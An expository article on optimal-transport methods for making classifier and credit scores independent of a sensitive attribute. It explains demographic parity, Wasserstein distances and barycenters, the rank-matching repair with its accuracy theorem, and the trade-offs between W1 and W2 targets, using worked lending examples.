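# Optimal-transport repair of classifier outputs: making scores independent of a sensitive attribute

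## Demographic parity and the mathematics of moving distributions

Optimal-transport repair is a family of statistical methods for making a model's outputs independent of a sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or age. It belongs to algorithmic fairness, a branch of machine learning, and its main tool is optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible.

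The usual example is a lender that trains a model on past loans. The model gives each new applicant a score, here an estimated probability of repayment, and the lender approves everyone whose score exceeds a threshold, say 0.55. If one group's scores are generally lower than another's, the lender will tend to approve a smaller share of that group, whatever the reason for the difference.

In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) analyze 2003 Federal Reserve statistics on 174,047 people in the United States who had both a credit score and a record of whether they had fallen seriously behind on a debt. The distribution of credit scores depended strongly on race.

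### Deleting the attribute

Keeping the sensitive attribute out of a model, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, mostly fails to make scores independent of that attribute, because other inputs act as proxies for it. US law already pushes lenders toward this approach. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars creditors from discriminating by race, sex or marital status, among other things, which in practice keeps race and sex out of the inputs of credit models.

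ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can all carry information about a sensitive attribute, as Sharma (2026) points out in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, adds that the length of an applicant's credit history may reveal their age but also helps predict repayment. Removing it eliminates a proxy for age but makes the lender's predictions less accurate.

Removing the strong proxies is not enough either. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visiting pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when they wrote. That fact alone is nearly useless for guessing a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many such facts, and together they allow a fairly accurate guess. A model will learn to use the combination during training whenever it improves the predictions.

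*Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MSE 125, simulates 5,000 people in two groups of about equal size. Ability to repay has the same distribution in both groups, but a proxy, something like a ZIP code in a segregated city, depends partly on ability and partly on group. Group membership also shifts the outcome slightly, so 49.9 percent of one group and 60.4 percent of the other have the positive outcome. A logistic regression on group, ability and the proxy gives the two groups average predictions that differ by 0.105. A regression on the proxy alone widens the gap to 0.147.

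The comparison somewhat understates how much unawareness reduces the gap, because the second model dropped the ability variable as well as the group label. With ability still among the inputs, the remaining gap would be about two-fifths of the original, by a rough linear calculation.

Evidence from real mortgages supports this. According to the literature review in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), researchers who replaced a traditional underwriting model with a machine-learning one found wider disparities both between and within racial and ethnic groups. They attributed this mainly to the new model's flexibility, not to any input that resembled a protected characteristic. Someone checking only the list of inputs would have missed the difference, which can be found only by comparing the scores.

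### Demographic parity and its rivals

Some notation helps from here on. Let $A$ be the group, $R$ the score, $t$ the threshold and $Y$ the true outcome, equal to 1 if the applicant repays. The lender satisfies demographic parity if every group receives each decision at the same rate. For approvals this means

$$P(R>t \mid A=a)=P(R>t \mid A=b)$$

for all groups $a$ and $b$. Statistical parity and independence are other names for the same condition. The idea is older than machine learning: del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, trace an early form to the four-fifths rule, which a Californian employment commission used in 1971. Under that rule, a selection rate below 80 percent of another group's rate is a warning sign.

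Take a toy lender with five applicants in each of two groups.

| Place in group | Group 1 score | Group 2 score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Highest | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.55, the lender approves four of the five applicants in group 1 and two of the five in group 2. It could equalize the approval rates by lowering group 2's threshold to 0.33, but each new threshold would need a new correction, and lenders change their thresholds. *findr*, a paper on credit risk by Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), notes that thresholds may vary across products, portfolios and economic conditions. This motivates strong demographic parity, which requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in every group.

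Demographic parity ignores who actually repays. Equalized odds requires equal approval rates across groups among applicants who would repay, and likewise among those who would default. Calibration within groups requires scores to match repayment rates, so that in each group about 80 percent of applicants with a score of 0.8 repay. When groups repay at different rates and predictions are imperfect, a lender generally cannot satisfy all three criteria at once.

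### Where to intervene

A developer who wants parity can change the data, the training or the outputs. Pre-processing changes the data before training. If the changed features are jointly independent of the group, so is the output of any model that uses only those features. In-processing changes the training, for instance by adding a penalty for differences between groups. Barocas and colleagues observe that this can give the most useful classifier, but the developer needs the raw data and control of the training pipeline.

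Post-processing changes the outputs of a trained model, so it suits a bank that has bought a model and cannot retrain it. Critics commonly object that it openly uses group membership, by applying different thresholds to different groups.

Optimal transport is useful in all three places because the task is much the same in each. Every group has its own distribution, and the goal is to make these distributions coincide.

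### Ranks, maps and couplings

The distribution function of group $a$, written $F_a(t)=P(R\le t\mid A=a)$, gives the share of the group with a score of $t$ or less. The quantile function runs the other way. $Q_a(u)$ is the score at rank $u$, with ranks running from 0 at the bottom of the group to 1 at the top. Formally,

$$Q_a(u)=\inf\{t: F_a(t)\ge u\},$$

the lowest score at which the share of people at or below it reaches $u$. In group 2 of the toy lender, three of the five applicants score 0.45 or less, so $F_2(0.45)=0.6$ and $Q_2(0.6)=0.45$.

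A transport map is a rule $T$ that sends each value of one distribution to a new value so that the results follow a chosen target distribution. In 1781 Gaspard Monge posed the problem of finding the map with the least total cost. Such a map doesn't always exist, because a map must send everyone with the same score to the same place. If a model gives half a group a score of exactly 0.5, for example, no map can produce a target distribution that lacks a clump at least that large.

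Leonid Kantorovich avoided this problem in 1942 by using couplings instead of maps. A coupling of two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ is a joint distribution of pairs $(x,y)$ in which the $x$ values follow $\mu$ and the $y$ values follow $\nu$. It can split the mass at one $x$ among several $y$ values, including the clump at 0.5. An optimal coupling always exists, as *Hybrid Wasserstein Distance and Fast Distribution Clustering* (2018) explains, whereas an optimal map may not.

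The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the best coupling:

$$W_p(\mu,\nu)=\Big(\min_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,|x-y|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all couplings of $\mu$ and $\nu$. $W_1$ is the average distance that the mass has to travel, and computer scientists often call it the earthmover distance. $W_2$ is the root-mean-square distance, so it weighs long moves more heavily.

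### Why equal ranks are the cheapest pairing

Finding the best coupling usually takes an optimization routine. Scores lie on a line, however, and on a line sorting is enough. The cheapest plan pairs the lowest value with the lowest, the median with the median, and so on up. The distance is then the $p$-norm of the difference between the two quantile functions, a standard formula that appears in Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*:

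$$W_p(\mu,\nu)=\Big(\int_0^1 |Q_\mu(u)-Q_\nu(u)|^p\,du\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The reason is easiest to see with two scores $x<x'$ and two destinations $y<y'$. One plan keeps the order, sending $x$ to $y$ and $x'$ to $y'$. The other crosses them. With squared distances, the crossed plan costs more by

$$(x-y')^2+(x'-y)^2-(x-y)^2-(x'-y')^2=2(x'-x)(y'-y),$$

which is always positive. Uncrossing a pair therefore always saves something, and once no crossed pairs are left, the plan matches ranks.

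Crossing never reduces the total distance moved, but sometimes it leaves it unchanged. Moving 0.2 and 0.4 onto 0.5 and 0.7 takes a total distance of 0.6 either way, while the sum of squared distances is 0.18 in order and 0.26 crossed. So the equal-rank coupling is the only optimal one when $p$ is greater than 1, as *Shape-constrained density estimation with Wasserstein projection* (2026) records, but for $W_1$ other couplings may tie with it.

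For the toy lender, the average gap in the last column of the table is $W_1 = 0.20$, and the root-mean-square gap is $W_2 \approx 0.21$.

### The barycenter

If the groups are to share one distribution, somebody has to choose it. The lender could move group 2 up onto group 1, or move both to somewhere in between. The barycenter is the choice with the smallest weighted total transport cost to all the group distributions. With weights $p_a$ that add up to 1, commonly the groups' shares of the population, the $W_2$ barycenter is the distribution $\nu$ that minimizes

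$$\sum_a p_a\,W_2^2(\mu_a,\nu).$$

On a line the solution takes two steps. The quantile formula turns the sum into an integral over ranks, so at each rank $u$ the task is to pick the number $q$ that minimizes $\sum_a p_a\,(Q_a(u)-q)^2$. That number is the weighted mean. And because no group's quantile function ever falls as $u$ grows, their weighted mean never falls either, which makes it a legitimate quantile function:

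$$Q_{\nu}(u)=\sum_a p_a\,Q_a(u).$$

*Wasserstein barycenters on metric graphs* (2026) proves that this barycenter is unique. With equal weights, the toy lender's common scores are 0.40, 0.475, 0.575, 0.70 and 0.85.

Under $W_1$, with unsquared distances in the sum, a weighted median replaces the weighted mean. If two groups have unequal weights, the weighted median at every rank is the heavier group's score, so the barycenter is that group's distribution and only the other group moves. If the weights are equal, any distribution whose quantile function stays between those of the two groups is a barycenter.

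Bell curves give the cleanest $W_2$ case. A normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ has the quantile function $m+\sigma z(u)$, where $z$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. A weighted mean of two such functions has the same form, so the barycenter of two normal distributions is again normal, and both its mean and its standard deviation are the weighted averages of the originals. The distance is just as simple. Since $z$ averages 0 and has variance 1 over the ranks,

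$$W_2^2=(m_1-m_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2.$$

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, draw this case with made-up scores on the SAT, the US college admission test. The women have mean 550 and standard deviation 100, the men 400 and 50, which makes the two curves about 158 points apart in $W_2$. The common distribution has mean 475 and standard deviation 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 both end up with 625, because each stood two standard deviations above the group's mean. (The caption places them at the 95th percentile, but two standard deviations is nearer the 98th.)

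Pooling all the test takers into one distribution would not change anyone's score, so the women's scores would stay as far from the men's as before.

### Origins

In a 2015 conference paper, Feldman and colleagues introduced the rank-based repair from which the later work grew. They had in mind the legal doctrine of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that a hiring practice could be illegal because its results were unequal by race, even if nobody had explicitly based decisions on race. The company had used intelligence tests and high school diplomas. Feldman and colleagues proposed altering revealing features like these while keeping them in the data. Their procedure takes one numerical feature at a time and replaces each person's value with the value at the same rank in a "median" distribution. It does not change the outcome labels.

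In 2018, statisticians in Toulouse and Valladolid recast the repair in terms of $W_2$ and extended it from single features to several at once (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*). *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) credits Paula Gordaliza, one of that team, and her co-authors with first proposing barycenters for fairness in machine learning, though the 2018 paper attributes the one-dimensional method to earlier authors.

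The next step was to leave the data unchanged and move the scores. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) did this for classifiers with $W_1$, both as a penalty during training and as a correction afterwards. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) used $W_2$ for regression, the prediction of a number such as a salary. After finishing, Chzhen and colleagues learned that another team had independently derived a similar result.

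## Why equal score distributions make decisions independent

A score $R$ that satisfies strong demographic parity is statistically independent of the group $A$. This is a strict requirement, but it makes anything computed from $R$ alone independent of $A$ too.

Let $D=g(R)$ be a decision, where $g$ is any rule at all. A person gets decision $d$ exactly when their score lies in the set of scores that $g$ sends to $d$, so

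$$P(D=d\mid A=a)=P\big(g(R)=d\mid A=a\big).$$

If a rule uses only the score, the probability of each decision in group $a$ depends only on how that group's scores are distributed. If all groups have the same score distribution, they also have the same decision probabilities. The rule can be a threshold, a set of interest-rate bands or a lottery weighted by score, as long as the draw ignores the group. Conversely, if approval rates match at every threshold $t$, the score distributions must be equal, because group $a$'s approval rate is $1-F_a(t)$.

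The argument holds only if the same rule applies to everyone and uses only the score. Suppose half of each group scores 0.4 and half scores 0.7, and half of each group owns a home. In the first group the homeowners have the high scores, and in the second the tenants do. Score and home ownership are each independent of the group, but a lender that approves only high-scoring homeowners approves half of the first group and nobody in the second.

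It is easy to overlook that equal score distributions don't guarantee parity when a decision uses a second input besides the score. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) argues for parity at all thresholds partly because doctors may change the threshold for a diagnosis according to a patient's family history. In that case, family history is a second input, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

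### Parity at one threshold and equal averages

Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022) observe in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* that thresholds rarely stay fixed once a model is in use. Sometimes the developer never learns what they are, because one organization computes the score and others decide how to use it. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023) give the example of COMPAS, a criminal risk score, in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*.

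A four-person example from Han and colleagues shows how little one threshold reveals. One group scores 0.35 and 0.55, the other 0.45 and 0.65. At a threshold of 0.5 each group has an approval rate of one half. At 0.6 the rates are zero and one half. (The paper prints the second gap as 0.67, but it is 0.5.)

Equalizing selection rates at one threshold can widen the gaps between groups at others. Jiang and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict which of a bank's customers, divided into five age groups, would take out a term deposit. They shifted each group's scores by a constant chosen to equalize the selection rates at a threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, the total gap between the groups' rates and the overall rate fell from 0.135 to 0.018, but its average over 100 thresholds from 0 to 1 rose from 0.134 to 0.367. The average also rose on a census income dataset but fell on two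 smaller datasets.

Equal average scores don't guarantee equal approval rates either. In another example from Han and colleagues, one group has four people at 0.4 and one at 0.9, while all six people in the other group score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but a lender with a threshold of 0.45 would approve one person in five from the first group and everyone from the second.

A neural network trained on US census data about employment gave a similar result. Its training penalized the difference between men's and women's average predictions. The averages ended up almost equal, but the two distributions still had visibly different shapes.

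### The distance as an average gap in approval rates

A developer therefore needs a measure that covers every threshold, such as $W_1$. For example, a lender might have four applicants in each of two equally weighted groups.

| Place in group | Group A score | Group B score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Highest | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

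Matching equal ranks gives $W_1=(0.1+0.2+0.3+0.2)/4=0.2$. Now forget the ranks and run the threshold from 0 to 1, approving everyone who scores above it.

| Threshold range | A approved | B approved | Gap in rates | Gap × width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
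| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.2 again. Jiang and colleagues prove that this always happens for scores between 0 and 1:

$$W_1=\int_0^1 |F_a(t)-F_b(t)|\,dt.$$

In words, $W_1$ is the gap in approval rates averaged over all thresholds, with every threshold counted equally.

Their proof assumes that the distribution functions are smooth and invertible, which isn't true for eight applicants. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) gives a proof that needs neither assumption. If a score $x$ from group A is paired with a score $y$ from group B, the distance $|x-y|$ is the length of the interval of thresholds that separate the pair, approving one applicant but not the other. So the average distance under any coupling equals the share of pairs separated at threshold $t$, integrated over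 all $t$.

The optimal coupling pairs applicants of equal rank. At threshold $t$, applicants fail if their rank is at most $F_a(t)$ in group A or $F_b(t)$ in group B. One applicant in a pair passes and the other fails only when their shared rank lies between these two numbers. The share of such pairs is $|F_a(t)-F_b(t)|$, and adding it up over all $t$ gives the integral $\int |F_a(t)-F_b(t)|\,dt$.

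$W_1$ also measures how many decisions change on average. Suppose the lender gave group A the scores of group B, rank for rank. The applicant who drops from 0.6 to 0.3 gets a different decision only if the threshold lies between those two scores, which has probability 0.3 if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Across the four applicants, an average of 0.8 decisions change, or 0.2 per person. Jiang and colleagues justify the $W_1$ barycenter as a common target on the grounds that it minimizes the expected number of changed decisions across all groups. This number compares the new decisions with the original model's, so it doesn't show whether the changes were mistakes.

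Two groups can have equal average scores but different approval rates, because the difference in averages is the integral in the identity without the absolute value signs. A gap against one group at low thresholds can therefore cancel a gap against the other at high ones. In the example with five and six people, each gap contributes 0.08, so the averages are equal but $W_1$ is 0.16. Becker and colleagues suggest reporting the two parts separately to show which group loses more often. In the eight-applicant example, group B never has the higher approval rate, so $W_1$ equals the difference in averages, 0.5 minus 0.3.

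Counting every threshold equally makes $W_1$ depend on the scale of the scores. If the lender halved every score and every threshold, no decision would change, but $W_1$ would drop from 0.2 to 0.1. Becker and colleagues warn that someone could hide a disparity by compressing the part of the scale where the gaps are large and stretching the rest. They propose weighting each threshold by how many people score there. For the eight applicants, the weighted measure is 0.25 both before and after halving.

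### What a small distance guarantees

A $W_1$ distance of exactly zero guarantees parity at every threshold, but real models rarely reach zero. Suppose that everyone in one group scores 0.499 and everyone in another scores 0.501. Then $W_1$ is only 0.002, yet a lender with a threshold of 0.5 rejects the whole first group and approves the whole second. $W_1$ is small because it averages the gap in approval rates over all thresholds, and the 100-percentage-point gap exists only for thresholds in a window 0.002 wide.

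Other Wasserstein distances don't help. Wang and colleagues also consider $W_\infty$, which bounds the gap between scores at every rank, but both it and $W_2$ are also 0.002 here. All of these distances measure how far scores have to move, whereas the gap in approval rates depends on how many people cross the threshold when scores move slightly.

The largest gap in approval rates between two groups can stay large even as the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between their scores shrinks to zero. Pagès and Panloup (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and discrepancies versus Wasserstein distances*, compare a group whose scores are all 0.5 with one that has half its scores at 0.5 and half slightly higher. As the higher scores approach 0.5, $W_1$ goes to zero, but the largest gap in approval rates stays at one half until the scores coincide.

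The trouble comes from crowding, and a limit on crowding gives a guarantee. Suppose one group's scores have a density of at most $C$, so that no band of scores of width $w$ holds more than a share $Cw$ of the group. Then

$$\max_t |F_a(t)-F_b(t)|\le\sqrt{2\,C\,W_1},$$

a bound that Ross (2011) proves in *Fundamentals of Stein's method*, a survey of techniques for comparing distributions. The other group's scores can be distributed in any way.

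The identity gives a short proof. Suppose the largest gap between $F_a$ and $F_b$ is $\Delta$ and occurs at threshold $t$, where group A has the larger share of scores at or below $t$. Suppose also that group B's density is at most $C$. As the threshold rises from $t$, $F_a$ can't fall and $F_b$ rises at a rate of at most $C$. The gap therefore takes a distance of at least $\Delta/C$ to close, and the area under it is at least that of a triangle with height $\Delta$ and base $\Delta/C$, which is $\Delta^2/2C$. The integral that equals $W_1$ includes this area, so $W_1$ is at least $\Delta^2/2C$. If group B has the larger share instead, the same argument works with the threshold moving down.

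With $C=2$, a distance of 0.002 limits the gap to about 9 percentage points at any threshold. Lowering the limit to 5 points requires a distance of about 0.0006, because halving the limit requires a quarter of the distance.

Sometimes the bound is exact. Suppose group B's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and group A's are the same except that every score between 0.5 and 0.6 is rounded down to 0.5. Then $C=1$ and $W_1=0.005$, and both the bound and the actual gap at 0.5 are 10 points. More often the bound is larger than the actual gap, as Gaunt and Li (2022) note in *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics*. It is also useless when both groups' scores come in clumps, as they do with a decision tree, which gives everyone in the same leaf the same score.

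A lender can avoid the problem by making its decisions change gradually with the score. If a rule's output changes by at most $k$ per unit of score, matching people by rank shows that the groups' average outputs differ by at most $k\,W_1$. For example, if the chance of approval rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.45 to 1 at 0.55, then $k=10$, and the approval rates of the groups at 0.499 and 0.501 differ by 2 percentage points instead of 100. Few lenders would want to randomize loan approvals, but the same bound applies to interest rates that vary gradually with the score.

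### How well scores reveal the group

Thresholds are only one way to use a score. Suppose group A's scores are 0.000, 0.002, 0.004 and so on up to 0.998, and group B's are 0.001, 0.003 and so on up to 0.999. No threshold produces a gap between the groups larger than 0.2 percentage points, and $W_1$ is 0.001. But the last digit is always even for A and odd for B, so anyone can tell the groups apart from it. A bank that fed these scores into its own flexible model could end up accepting everyone in one group and rejecting everyone in the other.

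Total variation distance detects this. It is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event,

$$TV=\max_E\,\big|P(R\in E\mid A=a)-P(R\in E\mid A=b)\big|,$$

where $E$ can be any set of scores, including "an even last digit". Scores above a threshold are one such set, so the gap at a threshold never exceeds the total variation. And $W_1$ is an average of those gaps, so for scores between 0 and 1

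$$W_1\ \le\ \max_t|F_a(t)-F_b(t)|\ \le\ TV.$$

A small total variation therefore guarantees a small $W_1$, but total variation can still be large when $W_1$ is small. Partial repair can thus shrink $W_1$ without making the group any harder to guess.

The link to guessing is exact. Suppose someone sees only a person's score and has to guess the group. Their balanced error is the average of the error rates in the two groups, so a coin toss gives one half even if one group is much larger. del Barrio and colleagues prove that the lowest possible balanced error is

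$$\tfrac12\,(1-TV).$$

To see why, let the guesser answer "B" for scores in a set $E$ and "A" for the rest. The errors are the members of A inside $E$ and the members of B outside it, which makes the balanced error

$$\tfrac12\big[P(R\in E\mid A)+1-P(R\in E\mid B)\big]=\tfrac12\big[1-\big(P(R\in E\mid B)-P(R\in E\mid A)\big)\big].$$

The best $E$ makes the difference in the inner brackets as large as possible, and its largest value is the total variation.

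In the eight-applicant example, the groups share the scores 0.2 and 0.6, and half of each group has one of these scores. The total variation is therefore 0.5, and the best balanced error is 0.25. Guessing B for everyone below 0.35 achieves this error, with one person wrong in each group.

Total variation thus limits the gap in approval rates under every rule based on the score, while $W_1$ limits only the average gap over thresholds and the gap under gradual rules. Even when total variation is small, approval rates may fail the four-fifths rule, which concerns their ratio. With a total variation of 0.05, del Barrio and colleagues' bound guarantees a ratio of at least 80 percent only if the lower approval rate is at least 20 percent. If the lower rate is 5 percent, the other group's could be 10 percent, a ratio of 50 percent.

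Most repair methods still use Wasserstein distances, partly because total variation is hard to compute. Two samples of finely graded scores rarely share an exact value, so the total variation computed directly from them is close to 1 even when both come from the same distribution. An auditor can instead train a classifier to guess the group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tests demographic parity this way and measures the classifier's performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. If the classifier's true balanced error is $e$, the total variation must be at least $1-2e$. A classifier that does no better than chance proves much less, since a better one may exist.

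## Repairing scores by matching ranks

The full repair gives every group the same score distribution in two steps. First it finds a person's rank within their own group. Then it looks up the score at that rank in every group, including the person's own, and returns the average, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. For someone in group $a$ with score $r$, the repaired score is

$$g(r,a)=\sum_b p_b\,Q_b\big(F_a(r)\big).$$

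Here $F_a(r)$ is the person's rank, $Q_b$ gives the score at that rank in group $b$, and $p_b$ is group $b$'s share of the population. The weighted average of the quantile functions is the quantile function of the $W_2$ barycenter, so the repair moves every group's score distribution to the barycenter.

For the eight applicants in two equally weighted groups, the repaired score is halfway between the two scores at each rank.

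| Place in group | Group A score | Group B score | Repaired score | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| Highest | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the lender approved two applicants from A and one from B before the repair, and one from each group after it. At 0.4, it approved the same three people before the repair, and two from each group after it.

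The repair never reverses the order of two people in the same group, but it can reverse the order of people in different groups. The applicant from A who scored 0.4 drops to 0.30, while the applicant from B who scored 0.3 rises to 0.45.

Chzhen and colleagues explain the formula with salaries. Suppose a minority makes up 20 percent of the candidates for a type of job. One minority candidate has a market salary of 40,000 dollars, and majority candidates at the same rank in their own group have 50,000. The repair gives all of them 0.2 × 40,000 + 0.8 × 50,000 = 48,000 dollars.

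A matched pair, one from each group, now costs the employer 96,000 dollars instead of 90,000. Chzhen and colleagues describe this difference as the extra salary that fairness requires. But the total wage bill doesn't rise if the employer hires from both groups in proportion to their size. Of ten candidates at this rank, two gain 8,000 dollars each and eight lose 2,000 each. Gains and losses cancel in the same way at every rank, so the repair doesn't change the population's average score.

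### The optimality theorem

The lender could also equalize the distributions in many other ways, such as by giving everyone a score of 0.4. The rank-and-average formula is preferable because of a theorem about accuracy.

Let $f^*(x,a)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,A=a]$ be the average outcome among people with features $x$ in group $a$. For loans, this is the true probability of repayment given everything the lender knows, and no predictor has a lower mean squared error. Let $\mu_a$ be the distribution of $f^*$ in group $a$. Chzhen and colleagues prove that if every $\mu_a$ has a density, then

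$$\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f^*)^2\big]=\min_\nu\sum_a p_a\,W_2^2(\mu_a,\nu),$$

where $g$ ranges over all predictors that satisfy strong demographic parity, including those that use group membership. Repairing $f^*$ with the formula above attains this minimum. So the unavoidable increase in squared error is the weighted sum of the squared $W_2$ distances from the groups to their barycenter.

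The proof starts by separating two sources of error. The difference $Y-f^*$ averages zero among people with the same features and group, so it is uncorrelated with anything a predictor can compute from them. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f^*)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*-g)^2\big].$$

The first term doesn't depend on $g$, so the task is to find the $g$ closest to $f^*$.

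Any predictor $g$ that satisfies strong demographic parity has the same distribution $\nu$ in every group. Within group $a$, each person's values of $f^*$ and $g$ form a pair, and these pairs are a coupling of $\mu_a$ and $\nu$. The average of $(f^*-g)^2$ in the group is therefore at least $W_2^2(\mu_a,\nu)$, which is the minimum over all couplings. Adding up the groups shows that the total squared difference between $f^*$ and $g$ can't be lower than the barycenter's total.

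The formula achieves this cost if every $\mu_a$ has a density. The ranks $F_a(f^*)$ are then uniform between 0 and 1 in each group, so applying the barycenter's quantile function to them gives every group the barycenter as its distribution. The formula also pairs equal ranks, which is the optimal coupling on a line, so the cost in each group is exactly the squared $W_2$ distance to the barycenter.

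The density assumption matters because a map must give tied scores the same repaired score. If half of a group ties at its lowest score, those members all have rank 0.5, so nobody in the group can receive a repaired score from the lower half of the common distribution. The eight applicants' scores don't have a density either, but the formula still works because the groups are the same size and have no ties within them.

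With two groups, the cost has a simpler form. If the scores at some rank are $d$ apart, the barycenter lies $p_2 d$ from group 1's score and $p_1 d$ from group 2's. The weighted squared cost at that rank is

$$p_1(p_2d)^2+p_2(p_1d)^2=p_1p_2\,d^2,$$

and averaging over ranks gives $p_1p_2\,W_2^2(\mu_1,\mu_2)$.

For the eight applicants, the squared gaps are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.04, so $W_2^2=0.045$ and the mean squared change in score is $0.25\times0.045=0.01125$. The changes in the first table give the same number, since $(0.05^2+0.10^2+0.15^2+0.10^2)/4=0.01125$ in each group. If the original scores are the true repayment probabilities, a person with probability $q$ contributes $q(1-q)$ to the squared error, which averages 0.1875 over the eight applicants. The repair raises this error to 0.19875, an increase of 6 percent.

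*Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) also derived this result independently, and proved a more general one. Its formula for the error added by a fairness requirement covers any requirement that depends only on how each group's predictions are distributed, such as a rule that lets the groups' average predictions differ a little.

In practice nobody has $f^*$. Repairing an imperfect model produces the scores closest to the model's own that satisfy strong demographic parity, but other scores that satisfy it may be more accurate. Suppose two equally large groups have the same true repayment probabilities, but the model scores everyone in one group 0.2 too low. The repair leaves everyone in both groups 0.1 too low, which reduces the average squared deviation from the truth from 0.02 to 0.01. Raising the underrated group's scores by 0.2 would have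 removed the error, but the repair doesn't use outcomes, so it can't distinguish a mistaken gap from a real one.

The theorem also covers only the squared error of scores. Applying a threshold to the repaired scores gives equal approval rates, but not necessarily the most accurate approvals.

### How the cost determines the target

The repair averages the groups' scores because the cost is the squared distance. With $W_1$ the weighted median takes the place of the average, so the larger of two groups sets the target. To see why, write the cost of choosing a common score $q$ at rank $u$ as

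$$p_1\,|q-Q_1(u)|+p_2\,|q-Q_2(u)|.$$

If $q$ moves a small distance $\delta$ from group 1's score towards group 2's, group 1's weighted distance from $q$ rises by $p_1\delta$ and group 2's falls by $p_2\delta$. If group 1 is larger, every such step increases the total, so the total is smallest when $q$ equals group 1's score. With more than two groups, any group with over half the population still determines the whole distribution.

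Suppose group A makes up 60 percent of the lender's applicants and group B 40 percent, with the same scores as before.

| Target | Common scores | Average distance moved | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_1$: group A's distribution | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.0180 |
| $W_2$: weighted average | 0.16, 0.32, 0.48, 0.72 | 0.096 | 0.0108 |

The $W_1$ target suits a lender that wants to change as few decisions as possible, which is why Jiang and colleagues use it. But it is unstable when the groups are close in size. If group B grows from 49 to 51 percent of applicants, the target jumps from group A's distribution to group B's, whereas the weighted average barely changes.

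In *Matching Code and Law*, Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017) argue for $W_2$. They object to imposing a privileged or majority group's distribution on everyone else and prefer a target between the groups. They also argue that scores lose usefulness at an increasing rate as they move away from an accurate value, so one large change does more harm than several small ones with the same total. They therefore depart from Feldman and colleagues, whose "median" distribution is a $W_1$ barycenter.

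The first argument is weaker when one group is very large. If the majority makes up 95 percent of the population, the $W_2$ target at each rank is a weighted average, with 95 percent of the weight on the majority's score and 5 percent on the minority's. This nearly imposes the majority's distribution on the minority. A lender that wants a target midway between the two groups would have to weight them equally and accept a larger loss of accuracy.

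The second argument depends on how the decision-maker uses the scores. Squared loss is reasonable if scores determine interest rates or salaries. If the decision-maker only checks whether each score passes a threshold, the number of changed decisions is arguably the more direct measure, which is a reason to prefer $W_1$.

Zehlike and colleagues give another reason to choose the $W_2$ target. Of all repairs that give every group the same distribution, the $W_2$ repair has the smallest total distortion of differences between members of the same group. This distortion amounts to the variance of the changes within each group, so moving a whole group by the same amount causes none. In the first table, group A's changes have a variance of only 0.00125, because most of the repair is a uniform drop of 0.10.

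### Other measures of prediction error

Developers usually train classifiers on cross-entropy (log loss), which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, rather than on squared error. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, extend the theorem to a broad family of losses. They assume that the outcome depends on a person's features and group only through the number $f^*(x,a)$, and that pairing higher values of $f^*$ with higher predictions minimizes the loss.

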